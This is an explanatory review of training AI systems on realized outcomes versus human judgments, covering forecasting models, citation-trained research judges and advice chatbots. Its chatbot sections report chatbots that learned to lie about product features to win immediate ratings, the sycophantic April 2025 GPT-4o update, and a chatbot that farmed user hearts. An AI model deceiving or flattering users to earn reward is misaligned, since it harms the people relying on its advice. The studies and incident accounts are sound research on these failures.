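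The flaw would explain why this training was worse than none in Levy's math experiment. If the right answer is 70 and the label is a random 0 or 100, standard GRPO should push the model's answer above 70. The flaw explains the collapse to 50 percent less well, because it doesn't distort the target when the forecast is 50 percent, where the odds are even, and it pushes any other forecast further from 50. The models may have learned too little from Wikipedia to tell the questions apart. A model whose confident guesses score worse than 0.25 can improve quickly by answering 50 percent every time.

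### Models that learned from outcomes

Other researchers have trained models on outcomes successfully, usually without the division. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had noticed the problem in practice in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With standard GRPO, 39 percent of their model's forecasts were below 10 or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 8 percent, though the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Their best model had 14 billion parameters and learned from 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 generated by software. Combining seven of its forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.190, better than the untrained model's 0.215.

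*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrast with Levy. The team generated questions from news articles and had a separate language model determine the outcomes from later news. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 of these outcomes, using the log score and subtracting only the group's average score. On 293 Metaculus questions from a later period, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times as large, without this training, scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven answers from the original model gave 0.239, so the gain didn't come from averaging out random variation.

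This shows that a few thousand outcomes can be enough, but not which of Levy's choices went wrong, because this model was also larger, read news articles instead of searching Wikipedia, and used a different score. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers the software that generated the questions, but they have released the model and the data.

Some of the improvement in such studies may come from learning how rarely the answer is "yes". The Mantic researchers scored forecasts on a scale where always answering 50 percent gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. A forecaster who knew only the "yes" rate in the previous tournament, and so answered 18.8 percent to every question, would get 22.3. Training on about 10,000 outcomes raised their model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models they tested, so the model had learned more than the base rate. The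 gain was only 3 points when the model didn't have their research summaries and forecasting tools.

A model can also learn more from each outcome if the question is open-ended. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, which a model is unlikely to get right by luck. They avoided yes-or-no questions because bad reasoning has about an even chance of producing the right answer. After training on about 52,000 open-ended questions, a model with 8 billion parameters matched much larger commercial models.

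Ye and colleagues had their model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, and scored every forecast against the event's outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training examples. Training lowered the model's Brier score, which adds up the errors for all possible answers and can be as high as 2, from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a model trained on one date per event. The model also searched for its own articles, but most of the improvement came from using evidence better. When the original model was given the trained model's articles, its score improved by 0.016. When the trained model was given the original's articles, it scored 0.060 better than the original.

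Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained a model to search, using 2,113 Polymarket questions. They report that it beat every leading model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But always answering 50 percent would have scored better, at 0.250. The questions were hard, because the researchers kept only those with market prices between 10 and 90 percent, but the market scored 0.189 on them.

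| Study | Resolved questions used | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 110,000, mostly generated | Brier | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | Brier | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Thinking Machines | about 10,000 | 0–100 scale, higher is better | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 | Brier, all answers | 0.731 | 0.626 |

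None of these studies directly compared prices with outcomes by training the same model on each for the same questions. The closest is a 2026 blog post, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, evidently by Levy. The author switched from prices to outcomes after building better tools for searching only old information, and got much larger improvements with a bigger model. Training on the prices of busy markets had brought quick gains on similar questions but carried over poorly to others. The author suspects that people discuss those questions so much online that the model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of reasoning. This is one person's experience, and the post's test used only 100 questions.

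An AI system can forecast well without special training. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Most of these are specialized systems from forecasting startups, which usually put a general model inside software that guides its research. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

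### Can a model trained on prices beat the market?

A model that predicted prices perfectly would always agree with the market, so it could never beat the market. An imperfect copy might do better by averaging out noise in the prices, as a model of a judge can outperform the judge. This is most likely in markets with few traders, where a single bet can move the price. Levy trained on the busiest markets, which probably have the least noise to remove. A copy would still repeat the traders' consistent mistakes and lack their private knowledge.

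Markets do make mistakes. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the firm's human forecasters with Polymarket on 16 races the day before the election. The forecasters had the better Brier score, 0.086 to the market's 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won a close race in Alaska. However, the firm was grading its own forecasters, and the outcomes of races held on the same night are far from independent.

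Training on outcomes gives a model a chance to learn where the market is wrong, but so far this has been hard. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) trained models to predict outcomes from a market's trading history, and none beat the latest price, though the test covered only 18 markets. The 2025 model by Turtel and colleagues also did worse than Polymarket, scoring 0.190 against 0.151 (lower is better). However, it made $52 on bets costing $433 in a simulation that placed one bet on every question.

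A model can be less accurate than the market and still make money. Suppose the market price is 50 percent on 50 questions whose true chance is 60 percent, and 95 percent on another 50 whose true chance is also 95 percent. The model predicts 60 percent for the first group and 70 percent for the second. Its average Brier score is 0.175, worse than the market's 0.149. But buying one "yes" share on each question in the first group costs $25 and returns $30 on average. A "no" share in the second group costs 5 cents and has a 5 percent chance of paying a dollar, so those bets break even on average before fees.

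The real model's profits had the same pattern. Nearly all came from questions priced between 40 and 60 percent, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The simulation allowed one cent per share for costs and assumed the bets wouldn't move the price.

More recent claims are bigger but harder to check. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a startup founder's claim that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

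### Leaked answers and copied forecasts

The surest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. This is slow, so researchers usually test models on past events and try to hide the outcomes from them. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which information about the outcomes can still reach the model.

The model's training data may already include the outcome. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but these dates are approximate, and newer models have been trained on events that were still in the future for older ones. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes a check on two GPT-6 models, which received only each Polymarket question, its event and its end date. Both claimed to know how most of the questions in the test period had turned out, and those claims were right about 98 percent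 of the time.

Search engines also leak later information. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and today's search engines rank old articles by what later turned out to matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020, they got articles about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the Capitol riot in 2021.

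Even the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher in 2025 includes the question because its answer is known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an answer already known in 2025 can only be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known data set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10 percent in another were trivial for a similar reason.

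A model can also get a good score by copying the market price. Afifi and colleagues found that when models could see the price, their forecasts all moved close to it and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened the leading models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training the researchers measured. If one model finds the price online and another doesn't, the difference between their scores will therefore mostly reflect that. Levy checked for this and found the exact price, or something close to it, in eight of 1,024 news summaries, too few to explain the small models' lead over Claude, which had received the same summaries. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the price and measuring how much each model can add.

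Leaks do more damage in training than in testing, because a model that can find the answer in the question can answer correctly without learning to forecast. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on their generated questions without removing these hints, it became worse at forecasting. Removing the hints fixed this, and further filtering let the model reach the same performance with a third of the data.

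Training on the same events twice causes a similar problem. Turtel and colleagues found in 2025 that a model memorized the results when questions were repeated, so they used each question once, in date order. The order matters because a model trained on an election's result can infer who won the primaries. But Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained in date order has always learned what happened just before each question, so it practices only short-range forecasts.

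*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaked outcomes by training on live questions and waiting for the results. A model can still copy the market's forecast, since the price is online from the day the market opens.

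## Judging research: citations or reviewers' verdicts

Scientists judge a new paper at least twice. Before publication, a few reviewers read it and advise a journal or conference whether to accept it, a process called peer review. Over the following years, other researchers decide whether to cite it. A reviewer's score is an expert assessment, and the acceptance or rejection that follows is a recorded decision. A citation count resembles a realized outcome because it comes later, though each citation is also somebody's judgment that the paper was worth mentioning. Training an AI on reviewers' verdicts therefore means using a few careful judgments made early, while training it on citations means using many casual ones made with hindsight.

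### How far reviewers agree

In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the two largest AI conferences, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, much as in 2014. They agreed least on which papers to select for special presentations. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

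Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, split each 2014 score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the reviewers' shared opinion of paper $i$, $b_j$ is reviewer $j$'s general generosity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After correcting for generosity, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

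Averaging should remove much of this noise. If the particular opinions were independent, the average scores of two three-person committees would have a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee influence one another, so some of their agreement comes from discussion rather than a shared perception of quality.

Agreement between reviewers is low in other fields too. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies that put it at 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

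More agreement among reviewers wouldn't necessarily help, since they, like hotline workers, can all make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence argue that varied mistakes may even be better than consistent ones, because consistent mistakes would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores for 414 accepted papers and the papers' citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did tend to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but not at picking out the best. Selection may partly explain the lack of correlation among accepted papers, since a paper with low scores got in only if the committee saw some other merit in it.

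Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, tested the judgment of another kind of expert, the papers' own authors. Before review began at the 2023 ICML conference, the researchers asked authors with several submissions to rank them. Among accepted papers, the authors' top choices averaged 27.4 citations over 16 months and their bottom choices 13.8. Sorting by reviewers' final scores gave a smaller gap, 25.6 against 17.6.

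One paper with 979 citations strongly affects that comparison. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers scored it below the authors' other papers. Each group has about 280 papers, so without this one the gaps would be roughly 10 citations for authors' rankings and 11 for reviewers' scores. The authors' advantage is more convincing among rejected papers, where their top choices averaged 12.4 citations and their bottom choices 6.4, while papers with higher and lower reviewer scores were cited almost equally.

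Research can also be judged by how much it disrupts earlier work. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found no significant difference on one such measure between accepted and rejected submissions to ICLR, another AI conference. Reviewers' comments may be more informative than their scores. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) found that the accepted papers with the most citations after three years had received stronger criticism and been revised more extensively.

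### A judge trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which of two papers would get more citations. Both papers in a pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, because older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations. The researchers kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30 percent of the larger count. For example, counts of 20 and 12 qualify, but 100 and 75 don't. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83 percent of them from physics.

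The model read the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, wrote out its reasoning, and picked one. The researchers trained it with GRPO, the method described above for forecasting, using a reward of 1 for the right pick and 0 otherwise. In testing, they showed the model each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it picked the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

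| Test | Small model, before and after training | Larger model, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from all fields | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025, after the training period | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| Physics papers, after training only on computer science | 51.8% → 60.6% | 64.4% → 70.9% |
| Which paper got higher review scores at ICLR | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |

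The larger model slightly outperformed GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 81.6 percent on the first test without special training. These test pairs were easier than many in the training data because their citation counts differed by at least half. Still, the gains on 2025 papers and on an unfamiliar field mean the model learned more than a list of famous papers.

Tong and colleagues then used the small judge as a reward model, meaning that its judgments determined the reward for training a second model. Given a recent paper, the second model proposed several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. With four ideas, the best might get 1 and the others 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With this method, the judge doesn't have to give any idea an absolute score, but a poor idea can earn a high reward if the others are worse.

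Three other language models rated the trained model's ideas above the original model's 81.5 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge not trained on citations, the figure was 73.0 percent, so citations added only 8.5 points. No human expert rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out.

### A judge trained on what journals accepted

Gong and colleagues argue that citations are a poor training target because they take years to arrive, reflect the prestige of journals and authors, and aren't available to an editor deciding on a paper. They instead used the tier of the journal that accepted each paper. Experts in each of eight social sciences sorted journals into four tiers. Software reduced every article to a short pitch of its question and theory, leaving out the methods, results, authors and journal. Models then learned to predict the tier from the pitch.

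Tuning raised the accuracy of all 24 models, by an average of 35 percentage points. The best accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0 percent in public administration to 85.5 percent in psychology. In management, the researchers also asked people to guess the tiers.

| Who or what guessed the tier in management | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading models without tuning, average | 31.1% |
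| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best tuned model | 59.2% |

This doesn't show that the model judges research better than the editors. Editors normally read the methods and results, but here they had only a pitch. The score also measures accuracy at predicting where a paper appeared, a task on which the model had been trained with thousands of examples. The data include only published articles, so the model had no examples of work that every journal had rejected.

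The models relied partly on surface wording. When the researchers cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent for a smaller tuned model, but only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent for the largest.

Another test suggests how much accuracy a model can lose when its developer waits for slow outcomes. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 judged 46.7 percent of new articles correctly, compared with 58.3 percent for the same model trained on recent articles. The version trained on older articles called too many papers exceptional because standards had since risen. A developer who waits five years for citations to accumulate can train only on papers at least that old. Using early citation counts avoids the delay but misses papers whose importance researchers recognize late.

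### Where the two targets agree

The most direct comparison comes from Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*. They first trained a language model on the reviews and scores of 16,861 AI papers, then trained it further on the citations of accepted papers. In the second stage, the reward for giving a rating $r$ to a paper with $c$ citations was

$$R = 10 - 1.8\,\bigl|\,r-\min(10,\,c/5)\,\bigr| + \text{bonus}$$

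The bonus is 4 if the rating is at least 7 and the paper has more than 150 citations. For a paper with 200 citations, a rating of 6.9 earns 4.4 and a rating of 7 earns 8.6, so the reward strongly favors identifying papers that will be highly cited.

The table gives rank correlations with later citations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Papers | Reviewers | Model trained on reviews | Same model after training on citations |
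|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most cited of those first rejected, then published elsewhere | 0.492 | 0.681 | 0.776 |
| 218 rejected papers that first appeared after June 2024 | 0.392 | 0.601 | 0.651 |
| Accepted papers (some used in training) | 0.18 | 0.289 | 0.427 |

In every row, the model trained to imitate reviewers predicted citations better than the reviewers did. In the first row, imitation alone accounts for two-thirds of the final model's lead. As with the model of New York's judges, the imitation probably did better because it left out much of the noise in each person's judgments. So the reviewers' scores contain a good deal of information about future citations, though it is hard to see in any one paper's scores.

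The evidence has weaknesses. Rasool and colleagues chose the 1,000 papers in the first row by their citations, and they can't rule out that the underlying model had already read about some of them. Simple models that used facts such as topic, year, venue and authors reached 0.53, better than the reviewers. The final model rated only 9.5 percent of the rejected papers that became highly cited 7 or higher, compared with 1.4 percent for reviewers.

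Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, found a similar pattern in biomedicine. On the website H1 Connect, invited experts recommend published papers and rate them good, very good or exceptional. A tuned model that read only abstracts could tell papers with at least three recommendations from papers with none 84 percent of the time. It predicted the exact rating of a recommended paper only 46 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent by chance.

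The results for citations split the same way. In the first task, the experts' choices tracked citations more closely than any model's did. Among papers that experts had already recommended, the link between their ratings and citations was much weaker, and GPT-5's ratings tracked citations better than the experts' did. So citations and expert judgments both separate noticed work from ignored work, but they often rank the good papers differently. Some of the agreement may be circular, because these experts recommend papers after publication, when they may already know which ones people are discussing.

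### Learning one scientist's taste

Two good scientists may judge a proposal differently because they value different things, and averaging their judgments treats that difference as noise. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to model these differences in quantum research. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality. To predict which of two proposals a researcher would choose, it weights the differences in their scores by how much that researcher values each criterion. If proposal A is one point more novel and one point less general than B, it predicts that a researcher who gives novelty more weight will choose A, and one who gives generality more weight will choose B. Written rules adjust the result in particular contexts.

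The system uses later evidence only during training. A student model judges a proposal from what was known at the time. A teacher model, given what happened afterward, identifies why the student erred and revises the student's scoring guide and rules. A check removes any revision that reveals later events. The system then adapts to an individual using 15 comparisons.

On ten further pairs from each of seven researchers, the system scored 0.693, where 1 is perfect and confident choices count more. The best alternative scored 0.642. Before adapting to any individual, the system scored 0.680, so learning individual taste added 0.013, or about one pair out of 70. But Fan and colleagues did find researchers who made opposite choices on the same pairs, and a single target can't match both.

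Hindsight made a larger difference to the shared part of the system. With a smaller underlying model, agreement with the reference answers was 0.667 when the teacher had later evidence and 0.533 without it. But a panel of language models had written those answers using the same kind of hindsight, so the result doesn't show that the choices were better for science. When the researchers replaced their shared model with Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge, the score for individuals fell from 0.693 to 0.644.

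### What citations reward besides quality

Field size is the simplest distortion of citation counts. A result cited by one in a hundred of its field's new papers gets 100 citations if the field publishes 10,000 papers and 10 if it publishes 1,000. Su and colleagues saw a related effect over time. Citations to their papers peaked around the deadlines of major AI conferences, with higher peaks for conferences that had more submissions. Comparing papers within a subfield removes only part of this distortion, because some topics in a subfield produce many more papers than others.

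Fame also affects citations. A judge that never sees authors' names can't reward fame directly, but it can learn to favor the topics that famous groups work on. Tong and colleagues checked for this with pairs of papers linked to the same senior researcher and, separately, pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so fame and topic don't explain everything the judge learned. The influence of fashion is harder to rule out. In one printed example, the judge picks a paper partly because of its topic and "citation momentum", which are reasons to expect attention but not evidence that the work is sound.

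Some researchers build these influences into their definition of good taste. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) score papers on seven measures. They give 29.5 percent of the weight to citations, 15.3 percent to the journal's prestige and 10.1 percent to the number of authors and countries involved, so a paper can score higher because it has more coauthors. They set the weights by how well each measure predicted citations and journal prestige in a set of quantum physics papers, then also used them for medicine and finance.

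### If the model directs attention

A citation-trained judge could also produce the citations it predicts, an effect called performative prediction. Suppose two equally good papers would each get 20 citations. Tong and colleagues' rules would exclude this pair because the counts don't differ. But if a search engine uses the judge to rank results and places the first paper higher, four researchers might cite it instead of the second. The counts would then be 24 and 16, a difference of 8 citations, or 33 percent of the larger count. The pair would now qualify as training data, and the next judge would be trained to rate the first paper as better.

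Rasool and colleagues warn of this loop and advise against using their scores to accept or reject papers. They also warn that authors might rewrite titles and abstracts to get higher scores. The loop should be weaker here than in cardiac arrest, because a paper that the model ranks low still exists and someone may find it later. But if a scientist drops an idea because of a model's output, there is no paper to cite.

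Training on journals' decisions could create a faster feedback loop than training on citations. Gong and colleagues suggest letting tuned models fast-track or quickly reject the papers they are most confident about, where their accuracy averaged about 95 percent. If journals did this, one model's decisions would become training labels for the next as soon as the papers appeared, whereas citations at least depend on researchers outside the journal.

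None of these studies measured such a loop. A journal or search engine could measure it by using the model's ranking for a random half of papers and comparing their citations with those of similarly ranked papers in the other half. A different test is needed to find out which target identifies better research. Researchers could train one model on citations and another on reviews, then compare how well the two predict something that neither citations nor reviews measure directly, such as whether other laboratories can reproduce the findings.

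## Advice chatbots: satisfaction now or satisfaction after the result

Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the advice as soon as the chat ends or after living with the television. Developers have mostly trained chatbots on the first kind of rating, which is easy to collect and available immediately. But a customer who wants a good television and rates the advice right away has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and most of the information behind that guess came from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore influence the person who rates it, whereas the model's predictions in the cardiac arrest case could influence the outcome itself.

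### From ratings to rewards

The standard way to train on such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually has three steps:

1. People see two responses to the same request and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these picks. It gives each response $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The predicted chance that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point means 73 percent.
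3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior.

The raters may be users, crowdworkers or trained experts, and some developers use another language model instead. The rating usually comes before anyone has acted on the advice.

### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define two values that a rating could measure. The foresight value is how well the person expects things to go after the chat. The hindsight value is how well they can be expected to go according to a separate world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next. In slightly simplified notation,

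$$\overrightarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\,[U(s,z)]\qquad\qquad \overleftarrow{V}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}}\,[U(s,z)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as which televisions have which features, and $z$ is the person's state of mind after the chat. $U(s,z)$ is the average result for someone who acts on $z$ when the world is in state $s$. The two formulas differ only in whether $s$ comes from the person's own beliefs $b$ (the first) or the world model $P^W$ (the second). What the chatbot told the customer still affects the hindsight value because it affects what the customer buys, but it no longer affects how good the purchase looks.

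Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and none of the three on offer has 8K. A suitable purchase at the best price is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest set has 8K and the customer is 95 percent sure that this is true, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. The hindsight value is −1 because the set turns out to be unsuitable. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. The lie therefore earns more reward than the truth when the chatbot is rewarded for foresight value, but less when it is rewarded for hindsight value.

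### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop to study this problem. Each customer chose among three products of one kind, such as televisions or laptops, and had one absolute requirement. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer could not see the features and had to ask about them. If the customer bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

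A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, provided all the ratings for training instead of humans. It played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop's service was better. In one version, it gave this verdict immediately. In the other, it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. They used 10,000 such comparisons to train each chatbot, starting from small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

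When trained on immediate feedback, one of these chatbots reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility fell to −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was only 0.41 but the utility was 0.18. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't.

The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online, assigning half to each chatbot. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

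| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

A shop that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have found no real difference between the two chatbots. But customers who used the first one scored below 0 on average, which is worse than if they had all left without buying anything.

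Real people made the choices and gave the ratings, but the shop was fictional and the chatbots' replies had been generated in advance. Nobody spent money or had to keep an unsuitable television, and "after the result" meant a few moments later in a five-minute study. The participants learned a fact about their purchase, which is a much weaker form of hindsight than using the product for a year.

### Does the simulator have to be accurate?

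A developer can't make thousands of people buy televisions to train a chatbot, so the method depends on simulated results. Liang and colleagues argue that these work even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading anyone. This holds only if the simulator has no access to the chatbot's claims. If the simulator is a language model, the developer has to leave the conversation out of its prompt.

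The argument is sound for random mistakes, which largely cancel out over many examples, but not for consistent ones. If the simulator wrongly assumes that refurbished laptops last as long as new ones, a chatbot that recommends them will get good hindsight ratings every time. It will learn to recommend them without deceiving the rater, and real customers will end up with laptops that fail early. The paper's main theorem shows that a rater who sees enough of the future will give nearly the same verdict as one who sees all of it, but it doesn't account for a simulator that gets the future wrong.

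The researchers also tested a weaker simulator, using the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model to predict the results instead of the 70-billion-parameter one. True utility was 0.12 with the smaller simulator, 0.18 with the larger one and −0.71 with immediate feedback. This is encouraging, but the task was easy. The simulator had to predict whether a product had a particular feature, which the shop's table already recorded. No table records what will happen if a user leaves a job or a marriage.

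The simulated customer was also checked against people in ten scenarios with 30 participants each. The model's preferred shop always matched the majority's, and its actions matched people's 95 percent of the time. These results support using the model to simulate shoppers, whose aims are simple.

Hindsight can be accurate but incomplete. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualified, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The customer later learned that its racks were adjustable, but not that a cheaper model had them too. The study's measure scored this purchase at 770/950, or 0.81, although the customer knew of no reason to complain. This is another case of selective labels, since the customer sees a result only for the product they chose. The researchers also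 tried "oracle" hindsight, which reveals full information about every product, and it brought ratings and utility closer together.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A real chatbot failed in a similar way at a much larger scale. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

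The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not claim to have measured the effect of the ratings separately.

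Before the release, the standard tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who knew OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave, thought the version's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' unease against the favorable results. It released the version because of those results, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

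The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The Decoder gives a less flattering account of the decision. It reports that the winning version, called "HH" internally, did well in tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that HH was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI, testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy.

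OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

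Training on users' satisfaction after the result would be an improvement only if the company found a good measure of it. Whether a user returns the next week is a realized outcome that comes later than a thumbs-up. But people return to things that flatter them as well as things that help them, so if The Decoder is right, this later measure favored the same bad update.

### Users and experts as judges

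OpenAI's expert testers, like the users, judged the advice without knowing how it would turn out. Users know what they want and many facts about their lives that never reach the chat, but they often lack the facts they asked about, and they are the ones being flattered. An expert can check the facts and compare the answer with a written standard, and has less reason to enjoy hearing that a stranger is right. A persuasive answer can still fool an expert who doesn't check it, and the same is true of an overseer who approves an AI agent's individual steps.

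In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained one reward model on the heart reactions that users left on the Meta AI chatbot's messages, and others on expert annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each but varying the weight on hearts.

Real users left 9.7 percent more hearts with a weight of 0.1 than with no weight, and 28 percent more with a weight of 0.3. Users normally put a heart on about one message in 1,000, so the 28 percent gain would be roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Scores on the expert-based measures of helpfulness and safety fell at both weights, and helpfulness fell further at 0.3.

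The chatbot's tone became more bubbly. When the researchers trained it too heavily on the heart reward, it kept adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart when they finish a conversation. The reward model also tended to give refusals lower scores, even when they were justified. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because users who left more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week, but the chatbot still learned to collect hearts by saying goodbye.

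### How a slight preference becomes a habit

RLHF can produce a lot of flattery even when raters like it only slightly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized version of the training, in which the new chatbot's probability of giving each response is its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescaled. Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is how strongly the training favors high rewards.

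Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original chatbot agrees with it 30 percent of the time. Raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one 60 percent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If all agreeing responses get one reward and all correcting responses get another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, agreement rises to 39 percent, and with $\beta=5$ it rises to 76 percent. If raters preferred corrections by the same margin, the same training would make agreement less common.

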